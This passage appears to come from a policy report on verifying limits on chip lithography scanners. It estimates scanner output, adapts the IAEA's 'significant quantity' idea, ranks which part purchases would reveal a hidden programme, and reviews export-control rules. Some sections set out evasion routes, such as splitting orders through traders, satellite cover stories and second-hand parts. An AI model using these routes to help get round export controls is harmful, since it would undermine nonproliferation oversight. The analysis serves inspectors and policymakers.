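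Other evidence points to a similar figure. Kandek (2026), in notes on an interview with the analyst Dylan Patel, gives about two million EUV exposures and 3.5 scanners for each gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin processors, or about 570,000 exposures per scanner. The 51 machines in ASML's slides that passed half a million also fit, although they were the busiest of about 180 that ASML had shipped. Chen (2026), in *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026*, gets a lower figure of about 300,000 exposures a year per machine. He assumes that half of the roughly 40 machines ordered by the memory maker SK hynix will serve 100,000 wafers a month with five EUV layers each. His result depends heavily on that assumption, and a company may also buy machines before it needs them. Half a million exposures a year is a fair round figure for a well-run machine.

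Kandek's figures also give the number of EUV layers per chip. A gigawatt takes 55,000 wafers of three-nanometre logic, 6,000 of five-nanometre logic and 170,000 of memory. If each memory wafer takes five EUV exposures and each five-nanometre wafer takes about a dozen, that leaves about 20 for each three-nanometre wafer. One machine could therefore finish 25,000 such wafers a year, or about 2,100 a month. It could do all 20 layers itself by changing masks, and Chen shows that spreading the layers across machines does not change the total.

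A wafer holds about 60 chips of the largest size. With two of them in each AI processor and a yield of 40% to 80%, a wafer gives 12 to 24 processors, and one machine gives 300,000 to 600,000 a year. Ten machines would finish about 21,000 wafers a month and make three to six million processors a year. The wafer figure may be somewhat too high, since an older SemiAnalysis estimate gives 15,000 a month for ten machines on TSMC's three-nanometre process. The processor count is certainly too high, because some of the wafers would have to go to the networking chips and central processors that an AI data centre also needs. By Kandek's ratio, ten machines could supply about three gigawatts of AI computing a year, with memory included. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast suggested to Patel that OpenAI and Anthropic would together add roughly four gigawatts in 2026.

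A state that already had immersion scanners could make many more wafers with one EUV machine. If it used EUV only for the five hardest layers and immersion multiple patterning for the rest, the same 500,000 exposures would be enough for 100,000 wafers a year.

### Twenty immersion machines

A similar calculation works for the 20 or so immersion machines reportedly planned in China for 2027. In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calculate that one of ASML's machines, at 275 wafers an hour, could in theory make at most 2.4 million exposures a year. A seven-nanometre wafer goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and the dozen or so critical layers need two to four exposures each. Suppose 40 of a wafer's exposures need an immersion machine and older scanners do the rest.

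If the 20 Chinese machines managed half of ASML's ceiling, they would finish 600,000 wafers a year, or 50,000 a month. At a 40% yield, that is enough for about seven million two-chip processors. New machines from a new maker will probably do far worse. At a tenth of the ceiling, the 20 machines would finish 10,000 wafers a month. At a 20% yield, the lowest that Fedasiuk and Torres cite for SMIC's five-nanometre process, those wafers would provide 1.4 million good chips a year, enough for about 700,000 processors. Even 1.4 million chips is close to the 1.6 million that Fedasiuk and Torres give as Huawei's target for 2026.

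These processors would be weaker than three-nanometre ones, and memory or packaging might run short first. The calculation also assumes that the machines align well enough for multiple patterning. Otherwise, even fast machines could make only simpler chips and would not add to the output of AI processors.

### A significant quantity of scanners

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem because they could not track every gram of plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a "significant quantity", which its safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20%. These amounts are larger than the minimum a finished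 bomb needs because they allow for losses in manufacturing.

The agency pairs the quantity with an estimated conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn a given material into finished metal bomb parts. The estimate assumes that the factories exist and that the state has tested the process and built the rest of the bomb. It is seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors should be able to detect a diversion within roughly the same time. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes this rule and its exception, which lets the agency accept longer times in a state where it has concluded that no undeclared material or activity exists.

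A significant quantity of scanners can be defined by the amount of computing they could supply. If the threshold is 300,000 AI processors a year, a little over a third of the 800,000 that Huawei reportedly shipped in 2025, the significant quantity for EUV is one production machine, which could make that many even at a 40% yield. For immersion DUV, it ranges from one good machine to eight or nine poor ones, and five is a reasonable working number.

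The number of DUV machines that would matter also depends on what the agreement allows. If it lets Chinese fabs keep using the 340 or so they already hold without restriction, five more would add about 1.5%, and a state would hardly risk discovery for that. If it had shut those 340 down or confined them to simple chips, five hidden machines could make most of the country's AI chips.

The time allowed for detection should be measured from the furthest stage the programme has reached, with assumptions as pessimistic as the IAEA's about everything else. If a production scanner is finished and a fab is waiting for it, installation takes months and processing a wafer takes about three more. The first processors could appear within six months to a year, so inspectors would need to look every few months. If the programme has only a pilot machine, yearly checks would be enough, because ASML took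 about five years to go from 10 wafers an hour to 170 and a follower with ASML's example might need half that. Starting from a full-field prototype, ASML needed about twelve years, but the Chinese government wants working chips from the Shenzhen prototype within about three, so inspectors who planned on twelve would be taking a large risk.

The agency also sets a required probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a given period. An agreement on scanners would need a similar target, such as a 90% chance of finding one production EUV machine within a year of its first wafer. Without one, two governments could disagree about whether a search that found nothing was reassuring.

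The analogy is weakest for undeclared machines, because significant quantities were designed for keeping accounts of declared material. A significant quantity sets the smallest hidden amount inspectors must be able to detect, but it doesn't help them find it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that an inspection system focused on declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, most notably in Iraq. Stronger agreements now add tips from national intelligence agencies and inspections of suspect sites.

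### Where research shades into production

A state can honestly own a production-grade scanner for research. The imec researchers compared their small discharge tool with an ASML NXE:3400B, which ASML sells for making seven- and five-nanometre chips in volume. Chipmakers also need pilot machines to develop a process years before they sell anything. Under a rule that exempted research machines, a dishonest state could give such a scanner to an institute and expose test wafers when inspectors visited and production wafers at night.

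A low-power machine can still matter. Under Hosler's product conditions, a machine with 15 watts entering its optics would expose about seven wafers an hour, or about 42,000 a year if it ran as steadily as a production machine. With 20 EUV layers per wafer, it could finish 2,100 wafers a year, enough for about 25,000 processors at a 40% yield. A dozen such machines would match one production scanner. But if the state used EUV for only five layers, each machine could support about 100,000 processors a year, and three would reach the significant quantity.

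A fixed power limit does not work for every design either. Shintake proposes a scanner with two projection mirrors and two illumination mirrors instead of ten in all. At 65% reflectivity, four mirrors pass 18% of the light and ten pass 1.3%, so he estimates that a 20-watt source would be enough for 100 wafers an hour. Nobody has built it at full field. His simulations show a resolution limit of 24 nanometres, which is coarser than ASML's 13 but finer than immersion DUV can achieve in one exposure. *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography* describes a similar design and also mentions proposals for EUV machines that replace the mask with an array of tiny moving mirrors. A state that built maskless machines would not need the mask supplies that otherwise reveal a production programme.

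Limits on what a machine does would be harder to evade than limits based on its declared purpose. Fedasiuk and Torres want export controls to define lithography machines by measurable properties such as wavelength, aperture and alignment accuracy, because buyers can declare one use and pursue another. An agreement could define production scanners in the same way and allow research machines a yearly quota of exposures. Inspectors could track use by counting the light source's pulses. In Hosler's model, a 250-watt production machine fires about 1.4 billion pulses a day, and a laboratory that exposes a few wafers a week would fire a tiny fraction of that. Inspectors would have to seal the counter and check that nobody had swapped the source.

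Speed and power hardly distinguish immersion DUV machines for advanced chips from those for simple chips, since even machines for simple chips expose wafers quickly. Alignment accuracy is a better indicator. A state could truthfully declare a scanner for 28-nanometre chips and later improve its alignment enough for multiple patterning, without a new building and perhaps without any new hardware that outsiders would notice.

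## Watching purchases of mirrors, lenses, glass and lasers

A scanner needs some parts that hardly anyone makes. If a builder has to buy such a part and outsiders can see the purchase, it can alert them to the project. The best parts to watch have few makers, few uses outside lithography and no easy substitute. EUV scanners need good vacuum pumps, but so do thousands of laboratories, so pump purchases reveal little. The mirrors in an EUV scanner come closest to meeting all three criteria, mainly because of how EUV light behaves.

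### How a multilayer mirror works

A lens bends light because light travels at a different speed in glass than in air. For EUV light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, the difference almost vanishes. The refractive index measures this difference. It is 1 in a vacuum, about 1.56 for DUV light in the purest glass, and 0.999 for EUV light in silicon. Silicon is one of the most transparent solids at 13.5 nanometres, but a layer 0.6 micrometres thick still absorbs about two-thirds of the light, so a lens thick enough to hold its shape would let almost none through.

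Ordinary mirrors have a similar problem, because reflection at a surface also depends on the difference in refractive index. The boundary between silicon and molybdenum, which has an index of about 0.92, reflects only about 0.15% of the light's power, which corresponds to 4% of the wave's height. The heights of reflected waves add up when the waves are in step, so ten boundaries can return up to 40% of the height, or 16% of the power. If the waves were out of step, ten boundaries would return about 1.5% of the power.

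Coaters stack pairs of thin molybdenum and silicon layers, each pair about half a wavelength thick, so that the round trip through a pair is one wavelength long and the reflections stay in step. Half a wavelength is 6.75 nanometres, but the pairs are closer to 7 because the wavelength is slightly longer inside the layers. Each pair absorbs about 2% of the light that crosses it, and hardly any light gets past the fiftieth, so coaters stop at 40 to 50 pairs. According to van Gerven (2017), the theoretical maximum reflectivity of such a mirror is 74% and the record was 70.3%. Reflectivity has hardly changed since, as *Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas* (2026) gives 68% to 70% for the mirrors in scanners.

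Light reflects eleven times between the source and the wafer, so a small drop in each mirror's reflectivity greatly reduces the light that reaches the wafer. If each mirror reflects 70% of the light, 2% reaches the wafer. At 65%, only 0.9% does, and at 60%, less than 0.4%. To work as fast as a machine with 70% mirrors, a machine with 65% mirrors needs a light source 2.3 times as powerful, and one with 60% mirrors needs 5.4 times the power. The lost light would be a serious handicap in production but tolerable in a prototype.

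Coatings of this quality are sold openly. On its product page *EUV optics*, the Japanese instrument maker Rigaku advertises molybdenum-silicon mirrors that typically reflect at least 65% of EUV light, for use in scanners and measuring instruments. An order for an EUV coating is therefore weak evidence that the buyer is building a scanner.

An order for a set of mirrors matched in wavelength would be stronger evidence. A molybdenum-silicon mirror reflects well only over a band about 0.56 nanometres wide, according to Montcalm of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. If the layer pairs on one mirror are 1% too thick, it reflects best at 13.6 nanometres and loses some of the light that the other mirrors pass on. A buyer who needs ten mirrors that reflect best at the same wavelength is probably building an instrument that reflects light off many mirrors in turn, and few instruments other than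 scanners do that.

### Shape and smoothness

The EUV mirrors that Zeiss makes for ASML are harder to shape accurately than DUV lenses. A bump on a mirror shortens the light's path by twice the bump's height, because the light travels to the surface and back. The same bump on a lens surface changes the path by only about half its height. The EUV wavelength is also 14 times shorter than the DUV one, so the largest acceptable bump on an EUV mirror is about 50 times smaller than on a DUV lens surface.

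*Optics for EUV Lithography* (Migura, 2019), a set of slides from Zeiss, gives the error limits for the mirrors in ASML's NXE:3400 machines. The overall shape must be accurate to within 50 picometres (trillionths of a metre) on average. The limit is 80 picometres for ripples of medium length, which spread stray light over the image, and 100 for the finest roughness, which wastes light. The mirrors are up to about 45 centimetres wide, and Migura calculates that if one were stretched to the length of Germany, 50 picometres would become a tenth of a millimetre.

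A prototype can work with less accurate mirrors. For ASML's first full-field machine the limit on shape error was 250 picometres, five times looser, and Kürz, also of Zeiss, gives the same figure in an earlier talk. If the errors of six mirrors are independent, they add up to about 1.2 nanometres in the light's path, or one-eleventh of a wavelength. The usual rule of thumb for a sharp image is at most one-fourteenth. ASML's machine still printed lines of about 30 nanometres, finer than immersion DUV can print in one exposure. The threshold for flagging mirror purchases should therefore be prototype quality, since a threshold of 50 picometres would miss the mirrors a programme bought in its first years.

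Mirror makers reach these figures by repeatedly measuring the surface, polishing the high spots with a small computer-controlled tool and removing the last few atoms with a beam of ions. Each mirror takes months. Measurement limits the accuracy, because a polisher can't correct an error that the interferometer doesn't detect. An interferometer compares the surface with a reference by overlapping two beams of light. Migura (2018), the previous year's version of the talk, put the spread between repeated measurements at about 10 picometres, or 20 if the operators also set up the mirror again each time.

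After polishing, a coater lays down the layers in a vacuum, and Zeiss keeps their thickness within 0.2%. For a 7-nanometre pair of layers, that is 0.014 nanometres, far less than the width of an atom, so it must be an average over many atoms. Fraunhofer IOF, an optics institute in Jena, worked to a limit of 0.015 nanometres when it coated the collector, the mirror that gathers light from the tin plasma, for ASML's pilot machine. The collector was more than 66 centimetres wide and weighed about 50 kilograms. Its layers had to vary in thickness from centre to edge because the light strikes each part at a different angle. It reflected 57% to 65% of the light.

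Purchases of mirror-making equipment are weak evidence of a lithography programme, because makers of telescopes, camera lenses and laser optics also buy polishing robots, ion-beam machines and coating chambers. An interferometer good enough for EUV would be stronger evidence, but a mirror maker usually has to develop its own, so there is often no purchase to detect. A combination of purchases could be more telling. For example, an institute might buy an ion-beam machine and a coating chamber that both take mirrors 45 centimetres wide, then book time at a synchrotron (a ring of electrons that gives off bright light) to measure reflection at 13.5 nanometres. Germany's national metrology institute tests full-size EUV optics at a storage ring in Berlin. Bookings at such facilities could be traced if the operator keeps records.

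### Glass that hardly expands

Each mirror turns about a third of the EUV light that reaches it into heat, which changes the mirror's shape. If part of a pure fused silica mirror five centimetres thick gets a tenth of a degree warmer than the rest, that part swells by almost 3 nanometres, more than 50 times the allowed shape error. With the same warming, a glass that expands by only ten parts in a billion per degree swells by 50 picometres, which is just about tolerable.

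Two kinds of material expand little enough when heated to be used for lithography mirrors. One is silica with about 7% titanium dioxide, which Corning in the United States sells as ULE and AGC in Japan also makes. The other is glass ceramic, a glass containing tiny crystals that shrink on warming while the glass around them expands. Schott in Germany makes the best-known one, Zerodur, and Ohara in Japan and the Lytkarino works in Russia make others. A buyer who couldn't get the material from American, German or Japanese firms might still get it from Russia, though possibly in a grade better suited to telescopes than to lithography.

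Only about half a dozen companies make low-expansion glass, but orders for it are a weak warning sign because astronomers buy far more of it than a secret scanner programme would. The Extremely Large Telescope in Chile needed more than 900 Zerodur blanks, each about one and a half metres wide, for its main mirror. Satellite cameras and the laser gyroscopes that guide aircraft also use the material. A glassmaker might still notice an odd order, because telescope segments are wide and thin, while scanner mirrors are narrower and thicker and need more uniform expansion. However, makers of EUV masks buy the same material, so a credible mask business would explain such an order.

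### Lasers, tin and wafer stages

The German firm Trumpf makes the carbon dioxide laser that heats the tin in ASML's light source. It delivers around 20 kilowatts on average, in about 50,000 bursts a second. Factories also use carbon dioxide lasers to cut steel, but those are less powerful and don't need to fire short, exactly timed pulses, so a purchase of a chain of pulsed amplifiers at this power would be worth investigating. Watching for such purchases would be less useful if solid-state lasers replaced carbon dioxide lasers in EUV light sources, because industry buys solid-state lasers in very large numbers for many purposes. That has not happened yet. According to *Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas*, solid-state lasers have in practice reached less than 30% of the efficiency that theory predicts in turning laser energy into EUV light.

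The tin droplet generator has almost no innocent use, but watching for one helps little. It is essentially a very precise inkjet nozzle, small enough to carry, and a programme would probably build its own from ordinary parts.

Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* notes that the Dutch company VDL is a key supplier of ASML's wafer stages. The stage checks and corrects its position 20,000 times a second. An order for a complete stage of that quality would stand out, but orders for its motors, magnets and position sensors would not, because makers of chip inspection machines and machine tools buy similar ones.

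### Parts for immersion DUV machines

An immersion scanner projects its image through a column of lenses roughly a metre tall. Most of the lenses are extremely pure fused silica, because ordinary glass absorbs light at 193 nanometres. Designers often use calcium fluoride crystal where the light is strongest, since fused silica becomes denser over years of intense exposure. A handful of firms, including Corning, Heraeus in Germany and Nikon in Japan, make one or both materials to this standard. But telecoms and chip companies use fused silica in large amounts, and calcium fluoride goes into microscopes, cameras and infrared windows, so purchases of the raw materials are weak evidence that someone is building a scanner.

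A finished projection lens, by contrast, has no use outside a scanner, and only Zeiss and Nikon make such lenses for commercial immersion machines.

The light comes from an argon fluoride laser. Eye surgeons use lasers of the same wavelength, but at much lower power and without the very pure colour that a scanner needs. Gigaphoton in Japan and Cymer, which ASML owns, dominate the market for the lithography version. According to TNW, the Bernstein analyst Lin Qingyuan told the Financial Times that a light source is easy to build but hard to keep stable at high power. A Chinese maker now supplies sources for older machines, which makes laser purchases a weaker warning sign.

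### Ranking the parts

The table ranks the parts by how useful their purchase is as a warning sign, starting with the most useful. The order is a judgement, and it assumes that the buyer uses a foreign supplier.

| Part | Makers of the necessary quality | Innocent uses | Would an outsider notice the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV projection mirrors | One for production (Zeiss) | Solar satellites, synchrotrons and laboratory tools, mostly a few small mirrors each | Almost certainly |
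| Immersion projection lenses | Two (Zeiss and Nikon) | None outside scanners | Almost certainly if new, rarely if used |
| EUV collector mirrors | A few | Research light sources | Probably, because they wear out and need replacing |
| 193 nm lithography lasers | Two main ones | Replacements for lawful scanners, laboratories | Sometimes |
| Complete wafer stages | A few | Chip inspection machines | Sometimes |
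| EUV drive lasers | A few | Research | Sometimes |
| Calcium fluoride lens blanks | A handful | Microscopes, cameras, infrared windows | Rarely |
| Low-expansion glass | About half a dozen | Telescopes, satellites, gyroscopes, masks | Rarely |
| Ion-beam, coating and measuring machines | Many | Precision optics of every kind | Rarely |
| Tin droplet generators | No open market | EUV research | Almost never |

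Solar satellites offer the best cover story for an EUV mirror. NASA's Solar Dynamics Observatory photographs the Sun at several EUV wavelengths, including 13.1 nanometres, and a mirror for that wavelength needs almost the same layers as one for a scanner. But the observatory's main mirrors are only about 20 centimetres wide, and each of its telescopes needs just two mirrors. The size and number of mirrors are therefore more reliable signs of a scanner than the coating.

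### A bill of optics

Listing the optics for one EUV scanner, and for ten with spares, gives a rough idea of how large an order would have to be. A standard scanner needs six projection mirrors, four illumination mirrors (two of which are arrays of hundreds of small facets) and a collector.

Collectors need frequent replacement. *In situ transformation and cleaning of tin-drop contamination on mirrors* (2018) reports that by 2014 developers had shown that a collector could last for more than 100 billion pulses, but a source that fires 50,000 times a second fires 100 billion in 23 days. In 2018 a life of more than a few months at full power was still a goal. Suppose each collector lasts four months, so that ten machines use 30 in their first year. Suppose also that the builder wants one spare set of the other mirrors for all ten machines and that half of the glass blanks fail during polishing.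 If every blank is as big as the largest mirrors, say 45 centimetres wide and 8 thick, each weighs about 28 kilograms.

| | One scanner | Ten scanners with a year's spares |
|---|---|---|
| Projection mirrors | 6 | 66 |
| Illumination mirrors | 4 | 44 |
| Collector mirrors | 1 | 30 |
| All finished mirrors | 11 | 140 |
| Low-expansion glass blanks | 20 | 220 |
| Weight of the blanks | 0.6 tonnes | 6 tonnes |

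The weights are probably too high, since many of the mirrors are smaller. Even if they were right, the blanks for ten scanners would weigh only a few per cent as much as the glass in the Chilean telescope's main mirror, which is well over 100 tonnes. An order of that size, spread over three years and two or three suppliers, would probably pass as normal trade.

Finished mirrors could not be bought unnoticed in the same way. Orth reports in *Top-Manager* that Zeiss is the exclusive supplier of optics for ASML's EUV machines, and that ASML is the only company that makes them. An enquiry from anyone else for even one set of projection mirrors would stand out. Orders for collectors could also be a useful sign, because a machine that ran day and night would need new ones long after its builders had finished the other mirrors. Better cleaning would reduce those orders, and researchers have been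 working on ways to remove tin from collectors so that they last longer.

Other designs would need fewer mirrors. Ten machines of Shintake's four-mirror design would need 40 mirrors plus collectors, and the two projection mirrors in each would be 54 and 18 centimetres wide. *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography* cites a design in which the light strikes four mirrors eight or twelve times, so the number of reflections does not always indicate the number of mirrors. The paper's own system would replace large curved mirrors with dozens of small flat ones, some with ruthenium and beryllium layers for light of 11.2 nanometres. An observer who looked only for large curved mirrors with 7-nanometre layers would miss it. Nobody has built Shintake's machine or the faceted one, and a secret programme with a deadline would more likely copy the design that already works.

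Ten immersion DUV machines would need a simpler set of parts: ten projection lenses, ten lasers and perhaps one or two spares of each. Orders for new lenses would stand out, but orders for lasers might not, because Chinese fabs already run hundreds of immersion scanners. If owners replaced the laser on one in twenty of 343 machines each year, they would buy about 17 a year, and ten more would be a noticeable jump. But if ten different fabs each ordered one extra, each order would look to the supplier like an ordinary replacement.

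The absence of orders is much weaker evidence than an order would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secret EUV programme would try to buy finished mirrors abroad only one time in ten, and that an observer would notice nine out of ten attempts. The observer would then see nothing 91% of the time if the programme existed and 100% of the time if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.91, so seeing nothing should barely change the observer's estimate of whether the programme exists. Zeiss knows who has tried to buy its mirrors, but those attempts don't show how well a laboratory in Changchun can polish its own. Frank Rohmund, who runs Zeiss's chip division, told Bloomberg TV in September 2026 that 15 years was a reasonable assumption for China to develop EUV machines, but that its progress was hard to quantify.

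### How parts reached the Shenzhen prototype

The best evidence of how parts have reached a Chinese programme is Reuters' report on the Shenzhen EUV prototype. Two people with knowledge of the project said that China was salvaging components from older ASML machines and buying parts from ASML's suppliers through second-hand markets. About 100 recent graduates were taking apart and reassembling components from EUV and DUV machines.

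These parts escaped the tripwire because the manufacturer had already sold them to a legitimate customer. The manufacturer's order records show where a part goes first, but after that only the owner knows where it is. This suggests a fourth condition for a good tripwire, that few used examples are in circulation. EUV projection mirrors meet this condition so far, because ASML says it can account for all 340 of its machines and the mirrors inside them. This may be why the optics held the prototype back while the builders found other parts.

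Networks of intermediary companies sometimes hid the final buyer, according to the same two people, so a supplier may have received an order for a suspicious part and seen only a trading company's name. Splitting purchases makes the buyer easier to hide, since selling one stage motor to each of ten traders looks like ordinary demand for repair parts. Intermediaries work less well for parts that the maker's engineers must install and adjust. A supplier that insisted on commissioning every large laser itself would learn where each one was first installed, though a determined buyer could have it installed at a front company and move it later.

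Reuters also reported, citing one of the two people and an additional source, that the prototype contained export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was not aware of such reports. If the claim is right, the prototype's builders still obtained parts that governments had singled out for control, but the claim doesn't show how. The components could have left Japan before the restrictions, come out of old machines already in China or passed through a trader, and each route would call for a different remedy.

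The auctions are the best-supported part of the story, because Reuters checked the listings itself and found that sellers in China had auctioned older ASML lithography equipment on the Alibaba Auction site as recently as October 2025. Its sources added that international banks regularly auction old chipmaking tools. These sales may be legal, and many buyers want a cheap machine for simple chips. The listings are public, so anyone could have recorded each machine's model, serial number and buyer as an early warning, but almost nobody was monitoring them.

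All of this came late as a warning. The builders finished the prototype in early 2025 and must have collected many of its parts before that. The public heard about it in December 2025, from people inside the project, though governments may have known earlier. In June 2026, American officials spoke of evidence that EUV-related components had reached Chinese customers. They could have been describing some of the same trade, but they published nothing that would show whether they were.

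### Zeiss lenses in a Chinese scanner

The projection lens is the clearest case for immersion DUV. In September 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that Yuliangsheng's machines contained Zeiss lenses. Zeiss said it sells lithography optics only to ASML. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive* (2026) relays that some of the company's prototypes still rely on foreign lenses and light sources, so it is unclear how many machines have a Zeiss lens.

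Both statements can be true. Every immersion scanner that ASML sells contains a Zeiss lens, and ASML sold 129 of them in 2024 and 131 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*. Industry insiders told the Financial Times that the lenses could be obtained on the secondary market in China. A lens could come from a scrapped scanner, or from a working one whose owner preferred to sell it for parts. TNW points out that nobody in the story alleges anything unlawful. The projection lens comes second in the table above, but it triggered no warning here because nobody had to place an order with Zeiss.

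Relying on second-hand lenses also limits the programme. A machine built around a used lens adds to China's stock of scanners only if the lens came from abroad or from a scanner that no longer worked. Taking the lens from a working ASML machine in a Chinese fab replaces that scanner with one that is probably worse. Yuliangsheng's reported target of 12 machines for 2026 and Aishengna's 20 or so for 2027 would together need about 32 lenses, equal to 9% of the 343 immersion scanners that Chinese chipmakers are estimated to have imported from ASML. SMIC and the memory makers are unlikely to give up that many production machines for untested ones. So if Chinese production reaches dozens of machines a year, the lenses must come from retired scanners, imports of used machines or a Chinese lens maker.

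An inspector could watch for the first two. Zeiss and ASML presumably know which lens went into which scanner, so adding lens serial numbers to the registry would cover the part that is hardest to replace. Owners would have to report when they scrapped or sold a scanner and show what happened to its lens. An inspector who found a Zeiss lens inside a Chinese machine could then trace it to the fab it came from.

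## Using export control lists and licence records

Suppliers' orders are private, so a government usually learns about a foreign purchase only if the exporter has to apply for a licence. An application describes the goods and names the buyer, the destination and the declared use. Governments wrote these rules to block sales, but investigators can also search the applications for signs of an undeclared scanner. How much they can find depends on which parts need a licence and what exporters have to report about the rest.

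### Parts on the lists

Most national lists are based on a common list kept by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). China is not a member. Each state writes the common list into its own law, which takes time. The EU's 2025 list follows the Wassenaar edition of 5 December 2024, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). The EU list came into force on 15 November 2025, three weeks before the next Wassenaar edition appeared.

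Lithography machines are item 3.B.1 on the Wassenaar list and 3B001 on the EU and US lists, where 3 stands for electronics and B for production equipment. Japan puts them under item 7 of a table attached to its Export Trade Control Order. The 3B001 heading also covers "specially designed" components, so an EUV projection mirror needs a licence even though no entry mentions such mirrors. The American definition of that phrase, which ASML also used in its June 2026 denial, leaves out ordinary fasteners and most parts that also fit uncontrolled machines.

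EUV scanners are easy to define because the control lists cover any scanner with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres. Immersion DUV machines use exactly 193 nanometres, so the lists define them by the finest pattern they can print, calculated as k₁λ/NA. The threshold is 45 nanometres. The Wassenaar entry has long set k₁ at 0.35, which gives an immersion machine a resolution of 50 nanometres and leaves it off the list. In 2023 the United States and the Netherlands set k₁ at 0.25 in their own rules. The same machine then has a resolution of 36 nanometres and may need a licence, depending on how accurately it aligns.

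According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the United States has not substantively changed its controls on chipmaking equipment since December 2024, so the entries from that month are still the ones to check. The table shows which entries cover some of the relevant items.

| Item | Entry | Reason it is there |
|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | 3B001.f.1.a | Wavelength |
| Immersion DUV scanners with alignment of 2.4 nm or better | US 3B001.f.1.b and a Dutch national list | Resolution and alignment |
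| Less accurate immersion scanners | US 3B993 | Resolution |
| Advanced masks and EUV mask blanks | 3B001.g, h and j | Use in lithography |
| Large pulsed carbon dioxide lasers | 6A005 | Power, whatever the use |
| Ion-beam polishing machines for non-spherical optics | 2B002 | Accuracy and method |
| Fast-discharging capacitors | 3A201.a | Use in nuclear detonators |
| Robots that polish optics with a small rigid pad | None | |

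An older edition of the American list, reproduced in Westcon-Comstor's *Annex a ECCN categories*, describes the EUV blanks in 3B001.j as having a reflector made of molybdenum and silicon. A blank with a reflector made of other materials could fall outside that wording.

Licence applications for capacitors could incidentally provide evidence of an undeclared lithography machine. The European Commission's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025) covers capacitors rated above 750 volts and 0.25 microfarads with a series inductance below 10 nanohenries. An EUV source that makes its plasma with an electric discharge needs capacitors that release their charge very fast, so its builder might have to apply for a licence. The official reading the application would probably be considering nuclear weapons rather than lithography.

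### One polishing machine under three sets of rules

Catch-all rules require a licence for unlisted goods when the exporter knows, or the government has told it, that they are for a restricted use or user. For example, suppose a new optics company in Changchun orders the polishing robot in the last row of the table, which a mirror maker could use to correct the shape of an EUV mirror.

An American exporter faces the strictest rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) includes controls on goods used to develop and produce chipmaking equipment. The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, so an exporter cannot safely ignore obvious signs. If the Changchun company says that it makes mirrors for scanners, the exporter must apply for a licence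 before shipping. But the rule covers only goods with an entry on the American list, even a minor one, so it would not cover a robot with no entry unless the buyer was on a list of restricted companies.

In the EU, Article 4 of the Dual-Use Regulation covers weapons of mass destruction, military use in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for illegally exported military goods. An exporter who knows of such a use must notify the national authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. The authority can also inform the exporter of such a use first. Making scanners for commercial chips is not one of these uses, and the military provision may not apply to China, because the EU's arms embargo on China rests on a 1989 political declaration. A German exporter who knew what the robot was for would therefore probably not have to notify the authority, unless the German government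 intervened under national law.

Japan's catch-all rule, which covers almost all industrial goods, works similarly. The exporter must apply for a licence after learning of a link to weapons, or after the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry sends a notice. The ministry widened the rules on conventional weapons in October 2025, but chipmaking alone still doesn't trigger the licence requirement. A Japanese exporter would probably also ship the robot, unless the buyer appeared on the ministry's list of suspect users.

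If the company instead claims, plausibly, to make mirrors for satellites, none of the three exporters has to report anything. Only the American rule requires an exporter to apply for a licence because the goods are for lithography, and it depends on the buyer admitting that use or the exporter working it out.

### How far American law reaches

American export rules also cover some foreign machines that contain more than a set share of American parts. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece by Amuse on X, Washington could not simply block the EUV machine bound for China during Donald Trump's first term because its American content was below the threshold. American officials instead showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, and the export licence lapsed.

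The foreign direct product rule gives the United States authority over foreign goods made with certain American technology or software, or in plants that depend on them, even if the goods contain no American part. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended this approach to more chipmaking equipment, but exempted exports from countries that the United States considers to have adequate controls, including the Netherlands and Japan. The extension therefore adds little information about sales from those two countries, which make almost all advanced scanners outside China.

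The Entity List covers foreign companies, institutes and sometimes addresses. Suppliers need a licence to send them almost anything under American jurisdiction, including goods that are not on the control list. SMEE has been on the Entity List since 2022. In October 2025 the bureau added 26 entities and three addresses, with 19 of the entries in China, nine in Turkey and one in the United Arab Emirates, according to the University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025). Listing an address makes it harder for a company to return under a new name at the same office. The polishing robot would need a licence if the Changchun company were on the list, but start-ups usually are not.

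In 2025 the US government tried to close that gap by extending the rules to companies owned by listed companies, then agreed to suspend the change for a year. An analyst checking a shipment needs to know which version of the rules applied on the shipment date.

American officials can also visit a buyer before or after a shipment to check whether the goods are at the location given in the licence application. In China, these visits need the cooperation of the Ministry of Commerce. If Beijing blocks a visit for 60 days, the bureau can put the buyer on a list of companies it could not verify, and later add it to the Entity List. A refusal may reflect a general dispute between the two governments, so it is weak evidence against any one buyer. A completed visit helps only with licensed equipment.

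### Who sees the records

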